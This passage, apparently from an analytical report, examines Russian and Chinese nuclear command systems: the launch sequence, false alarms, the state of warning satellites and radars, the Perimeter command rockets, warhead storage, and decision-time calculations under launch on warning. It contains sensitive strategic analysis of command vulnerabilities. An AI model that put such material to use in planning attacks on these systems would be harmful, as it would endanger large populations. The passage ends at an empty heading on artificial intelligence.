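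1. Warning computers detect a launch and raise an alarm, which they grade as "a single target," "a group of targets" or "a massive launch."
2. Officers at the warning and air-defense command centers evaluate the alarm and pass it to the General Staff. A large enough alarm may go up automatically, with the evaluation following behind it.
3. The General Staff's duty officer calls the leaders over Kavkaz.
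4. If the leaders agree, they use their Chegets to send a preliminary command.
5. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Russian territory.
6. The leaders order a launch or decide against one. A launch order goes out with a code proving that it is genuine and other codes that release the weapons.

In peacetime the command network physically cannot carry a launch order. The preliminary command connects the network's links so that an order can get through, and the military cannot issue this command without political permission. The General Staff can probably raise the readiness of the forces beforehand, but that does not make a launch possible.

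Because the preliminary command does not itself launch missiles, leaders could issue it on fairly weak evidence, which eases some of the pressure on them in the first few minutes. But the command also authorizes at least one reserve command post to order a launch later if the post loses contact with the leadership and other conditions hold. This is in effect predelegation that begins only in an emergency, so a mistaken preliminary command would be more serious than a mistaken alert.

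Podvig uses this sequence to argue that two famous false alarms were less dangerous than most accounts suggest. In September 1983, satellite computers indicated that several missiles were coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. The alarm had apparently already reached the General Staff automatically. Even if officers there had believed it, the most serious next step would have been the preliminary command.

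The other alarm came in January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket that Norway had launched toward the North Pole. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the launch set off an alert on all three Chegets. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source who knew of the events has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that aides demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin a day later. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

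A less well-known false alarm occurred in January 1978. The commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing the equipment to a visiting party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. Every higher command center received a report of missiles coming from China. Officers canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated warheads were due to land, and nobody started the launch procedure.

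### Satellites

Russia's current warning satellites, called Tundra, are part of a system known as EKS or Kupol. They detect rocket plumes in infrared from highly elliptical orbits. According to Hendrickx's *EKS*, the setting sun could easily blind their Soviet predecessors because of the angle from which they viewed the launch areas, and this triggered the 1983 false alarm. Outside experts believe the new satellites can detect missiles against the Earth below, which should make that mistake less likely.

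Russia's Tundra early-warning satellites may also relay firing orders to the missile forces. The space journalist Anatoly Zak, as quoted in a forum post by panzerfeist1, writes that they have a communications payload, apparently for this purpose. If so, losing a satellite would weaken both warning and command.

Russia has launched six of these satellites since 2015, and outsiders judge which ones work mainly by whether they still correct their orbits. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025), a website that Podvig runs, counted three as working in March 2025. That December, Podvig reported in the newsletter *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one appeared to be operational. According to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, one satellite had not corrected its orbit since March, another had apparently failed after a maneuver in July, and even the third had missed a correction that its earlier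 pattern suggested for November.

In a later post, Podvig wrote that the satellites "may not be dead yet." The website's *Early warning* page now lists four that may have been operational as of January 2026, including one that Podvig had counted as no longer working in late 2024. The number working in 2026 is therefore between one and four. Four should be enough to watch every likely launch area continuously, but with no spares. Reliable detection would probably require all ten planned satellites, some of them in geosynchronous orbit.

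### Radars and drone damage

The same page lists 15 dedicated warning radars at 11 sites as operational in 2026. Eleven of the radars belong to the modern Voronezh family. The other four are Soviet types: two Dnepr radars, a Daryal at Pechora in the Arctic and a Volga in Belarus. A radar in Moscow's missile defense system also contributes to warning.

The status of four of those radars is uncertain. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) reports in an August update that the Ukrainian drone attack on Armavir on May 23, 2024 appears to have damaged both Voronezh radars there, and that outsiders do not know whether they have resumed work. Three days later there were reports of an attack on the radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan, but it is unclear whether it was damaged. It is also unclear whether the old Dnepr at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula near Norway, still operates. The status of the other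 11 radars is not in question.

The two sites that Ukraine reportedly attacked are in the south. The radar at Armavir faces the Mediterranean and the Middle East, so losing it would barely affect Russia's ability to detect American ICBMs coming over the Arctic. The loss would do more to weaken detection of missiles launched from submarines in southern waters, especially if satellite coverage of those waters were also unreliable.

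### How missing satellites shorten the decision

According to the 2001 chapter, a "missile attack" signal normally requires satellites to detect a launch and radars to confirm it. Where satellites have no coverage, radar data alone can produce the signal, but the criteria may be stricter and the tracking time longer, even though radars detect missiles later than satellites do.

As a rough calculation, suppose an American ICBM flies 8,000 km in 28 minutes toward the silos at Kozelsk, southwest of Moscow, and a radar stands about 1,500 km in front of the target, roughly the distance from Kozelsk to Olenegorsk. The warhead would enter the radar's beam about 17 minutes before impact. The table uses the slower American assumptions for the remaining steps: two minutes to assess each alarm, five to assemble the call, three for a briefing, and five to send the order and launch.

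| Minutes after launch | Satellites and radar | Radar alone |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | 1 | 11 |
| Leaders on the call | 8 | 18 |
| Radar data assessed | 13 | 13 |
| Briefing finished | 16 | 21 |
| Latest moment for the order | 23 | 23 |
| **Time left to decide** | **7** | **2** |

The satellites add five minutes because officers can assemble the leaders while they wait for the radar. Two extra minutes of radar tracking would use up all the time in the last column. Under these assumptions, a submarine's missile with a 15-minute flight would leave no time even with satellites.

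More satellites would not change when the radar detects the warhead. The United States gains time from radars in Greenland and England, far in front of the targets they protect, and Russia has no equivalent toward North America. Podvig, writing on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), attributes this to geography rather than the system's quality. This lack of forward radars is also the main reason to think that Russia still plans to be able to delay its decision until after the first explosions.

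### Launching on warning or after the first explosions

Russian and American terms for these choices do not match, which has confused much of the debate. Podvig takes the definitions in this table from Gennady Khromov's notes on the Russian edition of the 2001 book. Khromov was a Soviet official closely involved in missile programs.

| Russian term | When the missiles leave | Closest American practice |
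|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | On warning data, before any enemy warhead lands | Launch under attack |
| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | After the first explosions, while the attack continues | No exact equivalent |
| *Otvetnyy udar* | After the attack | Riding out the attack |

According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on warning data alone, so English-language writers are wrong to translate the middle term as "launch on warning", as they often do. Its main plan from the early 1970s was to ride out an attack, accepting heavy losses. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

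In the early 1980s the Soviet Union added the middle option, in which missiles would leave their silos while warheads were exploding nearby. To survive the blasts, the missiles had to be hardened, from the electronics to the outer body. According to Khromov, this program cost about as much as building the hardened silos, which suggests that Soviet planners were serious about launching late.

Vladimir Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general, sees no reason to believe that current strategies no longer include launch on warning. Podvig agrees that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning but thinks doing so would have been extremely risky. The 2019 post cites President Vladimir Putin's remark that attackers "will simply perish," made while describing a scenario that resembled launch on warning. Podvig gives the remark limited weight because Russia's geography has not changed.

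Russia's published nuclear doctrine now mentions the option of launching on warning of an attack. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies. The version Putin approved in November 2024 keeps that condition and also allows nuclear use on reliable data of a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" that have crossed Russia's border. These include aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic weapons. The French research institute Ifri (2025) reads the new doctrine as lowering the threshold for nuclear use.

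Neither version defines "reliable data" or requires a launch. Podvig accepts that the wording suggests Russia might launch on sensor data alone, but notes that it may be meant to make an attacker less certain of the outcome. A list of when a president may use nuclear weapons is weak evidence of what the command system gives a president time to do. If Russia did mean to launch on warning, the gaps in its satellite coverage would be much more dangerous than under the older procedure.

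### Command posts, aircraft and submarines

A strategy of waiting requires command posts that can survive the first explosions. The 2001 chapter mentions a hardened command station near Moscow, another under Yamantau mountain in the southern Urals, and command posts on trains and aircraft that could deploy in a crisis. *Insurance against apocalypse*, an article from the Belarusian state outlet SB News, identifies the aircraft as the Il-80, a converted airliner.

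The best-documented reserve post is Object 1335, inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) translates a chronology from a poster about the unit that runs the post. Designers first proposed the post in the late 1970s, and construction began in 1982. They wanted a site that could survive a direct nuclear strike and still send radio orders, and surveys confirmed that the mountain's rock was "radio transparent."

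A 20 kHz radio signal fades to 37 percent of its amplitude within 1.8 m of seawater. This distance, called the skin depth, grows with the square root of a material's electrical resistivity. In dry rock that conducts 40,000 times less well than seawater, the signal would travel 200 times as far, or about 360 m, before fading as much. Engineers could therefore bury a low-frequency antenna deep in the mountain, where it would be hard for a blast to reach.

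Russia has recently expanded the site. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used Russian procurement records to trace purchases for it between 2018 and 2024, including more than 600 km of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. Podvig agrees that the site had a major upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated" because the poster's chronology indicates the post never closed. The purchases are strong evidence of construction, but they reveal little about who would make decisions inside.

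Russian submarines need their own links for the same physical reasons as American ones. Russia's ZEVS transmitter, on the Kola Peninsula, operates at an extremely low frequency of 82 hertz. Like the American transmitters that closed in 2004, it is too slow to deliver a full order. Tu-142MR aircraft can relay orders at very low frequency through a trailing wire, much as the American E-6B does. It is not publicly known how well these links would survive an attack.

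### Perimeter and its command rockets

Perimeter is a backup system for delivering a launch order after ordinary communications have failed. Western writers call it the Dead Hand, though Podvig prefers that name for the Soviet Union's whole method of retaliating after its leaders were dead. Perimeter is built around command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would fly over Russia for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and its codes.

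A transmitter on a rocket 1,000 km up has a direct line of sight to everything within about 3,400 km, so a single rocket over western Siberia could signal nearly all of Russia's missile bases. Surviving silo missiles that received the signal would launch without any action by their crews. Later versions of the system could also signal mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

The Soviet Union tested the system on November 13, 1984. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes a missile taking off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia and, about 40 minutes later, an R-36M intercontinental missile rising from a silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites monitored the launch, but it attracted little attention at the time. The system entered service in January 1985.

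*Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) describes how the command rockets have changed since then. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of Putin, founded the Dossier Center, one of Danwatch's partners in the investigation of Object 1335. The first command rocket stood in a silo. Mobile versions called Gorn and Sirena followed, built on the Pioneer and Topol missiles, and a newer one, Sirena-M, was due for delivery by 2025. Mobile rockets are harder for an attacker to find, which matters because the system is meant to work after everything else has failed.

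Reserve officers could order a launch without the president only under three conditions, according to the 2001 chapter. The president must already have authorized this kind of retaliation, probably along with the preliminary command. Sensors for ground shaking and other effects must have detected nuclear explosions on Russian territory. And the equipment must confirm that contact with the president has been lost. Podvig's later paper adds the loss of the General Staff's central command post.

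These conditions protect against several kinds of error. A broken cable in peacetime would not be enough, because no leader would have issued the preliminary command and no sensor would have recorded an explosion. A nuclear accident could trigger the sensors but would not meet the other two conditions. The protection is weakest in a crisis, when leaders may already have issued the command. A single explosion in Moscow could then meet the remaining conditions by destroying the links and triggering the sensors.

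### How automatic Perimeter is

Much of the argument over whether Perimeter is automatic comes from treating three separate steps as one. Leaders must activate the system, someone or something must release the command rockets, and silo missiles then respond to the rockets automatically. Nearly everyone agrees about the first and third steps. The dispute is over who or what releases the rockets.

| Version | What releases the command rockets | Reported status |
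|---|---|---|
| Original automatic plan | A machine, if leaders activate it and do not cancel in time | Rejected |
| Proposal from the 1980s | A machine, which leaders would switch on in a crisis after warning the enemy | Not adopted |
| System in service from 1985 | Duty officers in a protected command post | Supported by Yarynich and Podvig |
| System after its upgrade | Officers or a machine, depending on the mode | Asserted by one of its developers |

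According to the 2001 chapter, the Soviet Union rejected the original plan because nobody could be sure of stopping the sequence once it had begun. The idea returned in a memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's defense industry department, who complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. The memorandum is good evidence that officials considered an automatic system. It is also evidence that they did not have one in operation, since Belyakov would have had no reason to complain that a system already in use was being neglected.

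According to Khodorkovsky, Blair was the first to reveal Perimeter publicly, and Yarynich was his source. The phrase "doomsday machine" spread quickly, and Yarynich later clarified that people in a protected command post still made the final decision. The journalist David Hoffman came to a similar conclusion in a 2009 book, also called *The Dead Hand*. It distinguishes the idea of a fully automatic system from the one the Soviet Union built, which had a small crew of duty officers underground. Blair and Hoffman both relied on Yarynich, so these accounts only partly corroborate one another. The Belyakov memorandum is more valuable because it comes from a separate source.

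Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He recently wrote in a newspaper for missile veterans that Russia's leaders can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In Russian military usage, an automated system helps a person do a task, while an automatic one does it without a person. Khodorkovsky takes this to mean that once leaders have switched on the automatic mode, no officer in the bunker has to decide anything.

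Khalin was in a position to know, so the statement deserves more weight than Western speculation about the system. But Podvig says the automatic capability already existed in the 1980s and the Soviet Union did not use it then. No public evidence shows that Russia has ever selected that mode or would do so in a crisis. The safest description is a system with people in the bunker that probably also has an automatic setting.

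Podvig also doubts that having officers rather than an automatic circuit matters much at this point in the sequence. If the officers have orders to launch when a red light comes on, they may do little that a circuit would not. How much freedom the crew has to refuse is unknown.

An incident from the mid-1970s suggests that officers do not always follow orders mechanically. A malfunction sent an alert order to about 30 command centers of the rocket forces, and only one division obeyed, while the others recognized the order as a mistake. In 2026 Podvig called it an erroneous preliminary command, but the 2025 paper explains that it was an order to raise the alert level, not permission to launch. The officers were also working in peacetime and had working telephones, so their skepticism is weak evidence of how a cut-off crew would behave after nuclear explosions.

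### What Russian officials say about Perimeter

Serving officials rarely discuss the system. In December 2011 General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the Dead Hand as a threat in an online quarrel with President Trump, but he did not describe how the system works.

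Russian state media have since repeated the stronger claims without adding much evidence. *Russia Has Modernized the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System* (Yesina, 2026), published in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, calls Perimeter automatic but attributes the news of its modernization to the British and Danish journalists. *Expert Khodarenok Explained the Purpose of Russia's Perimeter System* (Tyulyubaeva, 2026) quotes Mikhail Khodarenok, a colonel and commentator, who told the state broadcaster that Perimeter would activate the nuclear forces if the leadership fell silent after a nuclear attack. Such statements benefit Russia even if they are inexact, because an enemy who believes them has less reason to try to kill Russia's leaders.

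### Artificial intelligence in Russian nuclear command

Khalin's "automatic mode" does not imply artificial intelligence. A circuit needs only fixed rules to check whether permission exists, explosions have occurred and a link has gone silent, and Soviet engineers could build one in the 1980s. The computers that produced the 1983 alarm also followed programmed rules. Tundra satellites reportedly process more of their data on board than earlier ones did, but that is not evidence that they use machine learning.

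The evidence about Perimeter does not show whether Russia has added machine-learning models elsewhere in its nuclear command system. Russia's diplomatic position does not settle the question either. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but by the end of 2024 Russia had made no matching public commitment.

Podvig would look for the danger before the sequence reaches the bunker, while computers are assessing the warning data and leaders are deciding on the preliminary command. Software already does much of the assessment. A more capable program might reject false alarms that the present one accepts, but it could also give leaders more confidence in a warning than data from two or three aging satellites can justify.

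## How China's system is organized

China built its nuclear command system to retaliate after absorbing an attack, while keeping the decision with its top leaders. Where those two aims conflicted, the leaders put strict control ahead of survivability, according to *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019). China has since built hundreds of missile silos and launched warning satellites, which could let it fire much sooner than the older system allowed.

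The Chinese government publishes nothing like the Pentagon's handbook. Cunningham worked largely from military textbooks, official histories and service newspapers, and explains in *China's Nuclear Shadow*, a ChinaTalk interview, that such textbooks exist because the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has to teach its own officers. Some Chinese bookstores sold the textbooks until about ten years ago. They are good evidence of what the PLA taught, but outsiders rely mostly on satellite photographs and American intelligence to learn what it has built since.

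### Who can order nuclear use

The Politburo Standing Committee, the seven people who lead the Communist Party, and the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the armed forces, must both approve any use of nuclear weapons and even an increase in their alert level. Xi Jinping heads both bodies. Formally, this arrangement is more collective than the American one, in which the president has sole authority.

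It is unclear how collective a decision to use nuclear weapons would be in practice. China's constitution makes the chairman of the Central Military Commission responsible for its work, and under Xi Jinping the party has insisted that the chairman has the final say on major military questions. No public rule specifies how many votes a nuclear order requires, or whether Xi could act alone if the other members were dead or out of reach.

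The only known alert of China's nuclear missile force was in October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union. Marshal Lin Biao, Mao Zedong's chosen successor, put the whole PLA on alert and dispersed the country's leaders. Some historians write that the order explicitly included the missile force, although its missiles could not reach a Soviet city. The episode is a poor guide to present procedure because Lin's intentions are still unclear and the country was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution.

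### From the commission to the crews

An order would probably go from the CMC to its Joint Operations Command Center, then to the headquarters of the Rocket Force in Beijing, and from there to a missile base, a brigade, a battalion and a launch company. The Rocket Force, called the Second Artillery until 2016, operates China's land-based missiles. The CMC has commanded it directly since 1967. Most other forces take orders through regional theater commands, and conventional missile units can too, but nuclear missile units answer only to the CMC.

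A computerized command network also lets senior officers skip levels of command. If an attack destroyed a missile base, Rocket Force headquarters could send the order straight to the base's brigades or to a launch company. This strengthens positive control, but it bypasses officers who might have questioned a strange order.

Much less is public about the other two forces. The navy commands the missile submarines, and Cunningham found little evidence for speculation that the Rocket Force would take them over. The air force's H-6N bomber carries the JL-1, an air-launched missile that the Pentagon considers well suited to a low-yield warhead, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report*. The CMC presumably keeps the same direct authority over these weapons, but no public source describes how an order would reach them.

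### What the removals of senior officers change

Xi has removed many of the people who would advise on a nuclear decision or pass on the order. The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026) describes this as the country's biggest military purge in half a century. The CMC once had seven members. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of two of them, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). Zhang was second-in-command, and Liu ran the Joint Staff Department.

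On August 28 China formally removed both generals from its supreme military command body. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that this left two active members, one of them Xi. By elimination, the other was Zhang Shengmin, who had led the military's anti-corruption body.

Liu's departure affects the nuclear chain most directly, because the Joint Staff Department runs the command center that would relay an order. Xi has also repeatedly changed the Rocket Force's leadership. In 2023 he replaced its commander with a naval officer, whom the party expelled two years later. By August 2026 newly promoted generals had taken charge of key commands, but many other senior posts appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

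The purges would not necessarily stop an order from getting through, since duty officers and their equipment would still be in place. The loss of advice is probably more serious, because a commission of two can hardly check its chairman, and a new or acting commander may hesitate to tell Xi that a warning looks false. The Pentagon expects the Rocket Force purges to be destabilizing in the near term but thinks they could eventually produce a more effective nuclear force, according to a summary by Erickson (2025), a scholar of the Chinese military.

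### Warheads kept apart from missiles

Under the older posture, the PLA kept its warheads in a central depot tunneled into a mountain in Shaanxi province and kept its missiles with units elsewhere. Warheads could leave the depot only when the CMC and the Politburo raised the alert level. Cunningham describes three alert levels.

| Alert level | Missile units | Warheads | Command posts |
|---|---|---|---|
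| First (peacetime) | Routine duty | Apart from the missiles | Basic posts only |
| Second | Preparing to carry out launch orders | Moving to the units | Reserve and rear posts staffed as well |
| Third | Ready to carry out launch orders | On the missiles | Reserve and rear posts staffed as well |

The entries for warheads at the two higher levels are inferences, because the Chinese texts do not make clear when crews fit them.

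Storing warheads apart from missiles provides negative control without complicated technology. Neither a rogue missile crew nor the depot's staff could launch a nuclear weapon alone, and a forged order would have to deceive both. This mattered because for decades China may have had no code locks. In the 1990s its weapons scientists asked the United States for help with them but received none. China has probably since developed its own, perhaps with Russian assistance. It in any case continued to store warheads separately, which Cunningham takes as a sign of how much its leaders value control.

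Storing warheads away from their missiles delays retaliation. The silo field at Hami, in the far west, is about 1,500 km from the depot, so a train averaging 60 km per hour would need at least 25 hours to deliver a warhead. A country that plans to retaliate days after an attack can accept that delay if the depot and the railways survive. Otherwise it must send the warheads out during the crisis, when an enemy might mistake the movement for preparations to strike first. The reserve and rear command posts would also be empty if an attack came by surprise.

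### What silos, mobile missiles and submarines change

In March 2026, U.S. Strategic Command told Congress that China had more than 600 warheads, 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles and six missile submarines. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, an independent estimate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also puts the stockpile at about 600 warheads. Solid fuel stays in the missile, so crews can launch within minutes. China's older DF-5 uses liquid fuel, which crews traditionally load before a launch.

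Not every silo has a missile. The Pentagon believes China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists 150 warheads for the 320 launchers. If each missile carries one warhead, more than half of the silos would be empty.

A missile in a silo may not have a warhead. If the warheads are still in Shaanxi, the silos cannot respond within the half hour an incoming missile takes to arrive. Either China has fitted warheads to some missiles in peacetime, or its silos cannot yet launch on warning. In April 2026 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that China was deploying nuclear missiles at higher readiness than in the past, according to The Washington Times (2026). This suggests that some of them do have warheads. If so, China would have to rely on code locks and crew discipline to prevent unauthorized launches,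 rather than on keeping warheads far from the missiles. Outsiders know very little about either the locks or the crews' discipline.

China could fire many more of its silo missiles if it launched them before an attack hit. Suppose 150 of the silos hold missiles with one warhead each, and an attack destroys 90 percent of all silos. About 15 of those missiles would survive if China waited, but it could fire all 150 if it launched in time. However, launching early on a false alarm could send 150 warheads at a country that had not attacked.

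The silos would also be useful to a country that plans to ride out an attack, so they do not prove that China intends to launch on warning. An attacker who could not tell loaded silos from empty ones would have to use 640 warheads to aim two at each of the 320.

Mobile missiles have less need to launch early because they can hide. The Bulletin's table lists 104 launchers for the DF-31A and DF-31AG. The newer DF-31AG can probably fire from unsurveyed sites. In 2014, Chinese military newspapers described communications units training to set up a field command network within 30 minutes. An intercontinental missile takes about that long to arrive, so a brigade caught on the move might miss an order to launch on warning but could still retaliate later.

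China's practice of storing warheads apart from their missiles is hardest to maintain with submarines. A submarine on patrol cannot deter an attack if its warheads are in a mountain in Shaanxi, but putting them on board gives a distant crew everything it needs to launch except permission. In 2019 it was unclear whether Chinese submarines would carry nuclear-armed missiles in peacetime. The navy is now refitting its Type 094 submarines with the JL-3 missile, whose longer range lets the submarines threaten more of the United States from waters near China, where other Chinese forces can protect them.

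### Satellites, radars and Russian help

In 2019 Cunningham wrote that China had no missile-warning satellites and was unlikely to have a working system for about another decade, but China moved much faster. The Pentagon now describes a group of infrared satellites in geosynchronous orbit, called Tongxun Jishu Shiyan or Huoyan-1. China added two in 2024 and early 2025. Erickson (2025), summarizing the Pentagon's findings, reports that the satellites can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command center within three to four minutes.

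Those times are plausible, but they measure speed and not reliability, and no public record shows how often the satellites raise false alarms.

Large phased-array radars can probably track warheads thousands of kilometers away. In 2019 China had three, in Heilongjiang in the northeast, Fujian in the southeast and Xinjiang in the northwest. Like Russia, it has no radars on distant allied territory. But the silo fields at Hami and Yumen are roughly 2,000 km from the nearest sea, so radars in eastern China are well in front of them if missiles come from the Pacific. There is much less Chinese territory north of the silos, the direction from which American ICBMs would arrive after crossing Russia.

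In October 2019 President Putin said that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system, and Russian newspapers reported a software contract worth about $60 million. That sum could pay for useful modeling, but not for a network of satellites and radars. There is no public evidence that the two countries exchange live warning data, and Russia may not have much to offer because it has few working warning satellites of its own.

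### Early warning counterstrike

The Pentagon uses the term "early warning counterstrike" for a Chinese launch after warning of a missile attack but before the first enemy explosion. Americans call the same practice launch under attack. The Pentagon's latest annual report on the Chinese military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), assesses that China "probably made progress" toward this capability in 2024, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

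The Pentagon bases this partly on the satellites and the loaded silos, which it considers "very likely intended to support" such a counterstrike, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The Pentagon also cites training in December 2024, when the PLA fired several ICBMs in rapid succession, which it took as a sign that China could quickly launch many missiles from silos. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon expects China to keep practicing for the rest of the decade.

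The training could have other explanations. *CMPR 2024 thoughts* (2024), a post on the independent analyst's blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, discusses an earlier launch of several missiles that the Pentagon had also linked to launch on warning. The analyst suspected that the missiles came from practice silos at Jilantai, in northern China, and that the launch was therefore more likely a drill than a test of the missile, but cautioned that outsiders could not know its exact purpose. A force that had survived an attack would also want to fire its remaining missiles quickly, before a second wave arrived. The satellites are stronger evidence of launch on warning, though even a country that never launched early would want warning so that it could disperse its mobile missiles and move its leaders to safety.

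American officials differ in how strongly they describe China's move toward launch on warning. The Pentagon's report describes progress toward a capability. Gebara, an Air Force general, told a House subcommittee in April that there had been a "policy shift" toward launch on warning (Gebara 2026). China has announced no such change. When reporters asked about the loaded silos, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not address the details and accused the United States of looking for a pretext to upgrade its own forces, according to The Edge Singapore.

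Chinese military writers have discussed the option for more than a decade. In the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, scholars at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that China could launch once it had confirmed an enemy's nuclear launch, without waiting for the warheads to explode. Another PLA textbook, from 2015, made a similar suggestion. These books show that senior military scholars took the idea seriously, but China's leaders may not have adopted it. Cunningham found that Chinese strategists were divided, and that some worried the policy left too little room for error if an alarm was false.

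In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) uses Chinese sources to argue that the arsenal's growth fits an old strategy, in which the force's size and shape have followed the leaders' judgment of who the main adversary is since the 1960s. Zhang therefore rejects the common view in Washington that China is sprinting toward parity with the United States. The study does not settle whether China would launch on warning. Zhang and the Pentagon could both be right, because Chinese planners could regard an early launch as another form of retaliation.

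### How long the leaders would have

If an American submarine in the Pacific fired at one of the western silo fields from 7,000 km away, the missile would take about 26 minutes to arrive. The table for this scenario uses the Pentagon's estimates for the Chinese satellites and the times from the Russian timetable for the other steps.

| Minutes after launch | Fired from 7,000 km | Fired from 3,000 km |
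|---|---|---|
| Missile detected | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alert reaches the command center | 4 | 4 |
| Alarm assessed | 6 | 6 |
| Leaders on the call | 11 | 11 |
| Briefing finished | 14 | 14 |
| Latest moment for the order | 21 | 10 |
| **Time left to decide** | **7** | **None (4 short)** |

A radar 2,000 km in front of the silos, on the longer-range missile's path, would detect it about eight minutes after launch. Officers could assess the radar data before the leaders had joined the call, so confirmation by a second kind of sensor would add no delay. In the 3,000 km case, the submarine must be within about 1,000 km of the Chinese coast, which is possible but more dangerous for its crew.

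A collective decision makes the schedule harder to meet. If each of the seven members of the Standing Committee had a 90 percent chance of joining within five minutes, independently of the others, there would be a 48 percent chance that all seven joined in time and a 99.7 percent chance that at least four did. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore prevent a launch on warning about half the time, while requiring a majority would rarely do so. China could also let Xi decide alone, or have the leaders agree in a crisis on what to do if an alarm came, but either would weaken the collective control that the older system was built around.

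### Launching on warning and no first use

In 1964 China pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. The 2013 textbook by PLA scholars treats an early launch as compatible with that pledge, on the grounds that an enemy that has fired nuclear missiles has already used them first, even if none has exploded. Some other Chinese strategists dispute this. Gebara raises a different objection, that the new posture and weapons give China's leaders options for nuclear coercion regardless of the pledge.

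The textbook's argument works only if the warning is correct. If China launched after a false alarm, it would break its no-first-use pledge, even though its leaders had intended to retaliate. Even accurate sensors could lead to the same result, because they cannot distinguish a nuclear payload from a conventional one. The United States is fielding hypersonic gliders with conventional warheads, and Chinese leaders could mistake an attack with them for a nuclear one.

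Waiting for a nuclear explosion before launching avoids both errors. The PLA began work in 1974 on a system for detecting nuclear blasts and had a ground-based network by the late 1980s. Its official glossary lists several detection methods, including ground shaking, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic pulse and radiation. This evidence would confirm that the attack was nuclear, but it could come too late to save most of the silo missiles. China could copy the Soviet approach of launching after the first explosions while the attack continued, though nothing public suggests that it has. Under a launch-on-warning posture, China could still intend to keep its no-first-use pledge, but keeping it would depend on the accuracy of its sensors.

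### Reaching the missile units

Rocket Force units can receive orders by radio, satellite and cable, including a dedicated fiber-optic network that probably entered service in 1999. Each nuclear brigade relies on a communications regiment that practices switching between wireless and wired links and hopping between frequencies to avoid jamming. If all these links fail, an officer can deliver the order by hand, but this might take hours, a delay that is tolerable only in a system designed to retaliate late.

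In April 2024 Xi abolished the Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and information operations, and created a separate Information Support Force to run the PLA's shared networks. It answers directly to the CMC. Its exact role in nuclear command is not public. It may well maintain the links between headquarters, with the Rocket Force's own network carrying orders to its units. Having one force manage the shared networks should make them easier to connect and repair, but a fault in shared equipment could affect nuclear and conventional forces at the same time.

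Sharing between nuclear and conventional forces also creates a danger of misreading, which Acton calls entanglement. The DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead and appears to have completely replaced the older DF-21 in the nuclear role. The Bulletin's table lists 300 DF-26 launchers but only 100 nuclear warheads for them. An American attack on conventional DF-26 units might therefore destroy nuclear ones or cut their communications. Cunningham judged in 2019 that the command networks for conventional and nuclear missiles were becoming more separate, since many conventional units had to work with the theater commands. But missile bases still controlled both kinds of brigade, and open sources offered no firm confirmation of the trend.

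### Reaching the submarines

The Chinese researcher Wu Riqiang has identified two stations, in Shaanxi and Henan, that China uses to transmit to its submarines. They operate at super low frequency (30 to 300 hertz), as did the American transmitters that closed in 2004, and like them are too slow to send a full order. Chinese publications suggest that the PLA has also studied relay aircraft and satellite links.

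According to Wu, the same two stations serve the navy's attack submarines. In a war over Taiwan, the United States might want to destroy the stations to hamper submarines hunting American ships. China could see this as an attempt to cut off communication with its nuclear missiles.

No courier can find a submarine on patrol, so Chinese leaders have to decide in advance what a crew should do if it loses contact. They could predelegate authority to fire or accept that an isolated submarine would never retaliate. Cunningham found no evidence that Chinese leaders have predelegated nuclear authority to anyone. Keeping the submarines near the coast makes the choice less urgent, because more links can reach them there, but it also narrows the area an enemy has to search.

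### Automation and artificial intelligence

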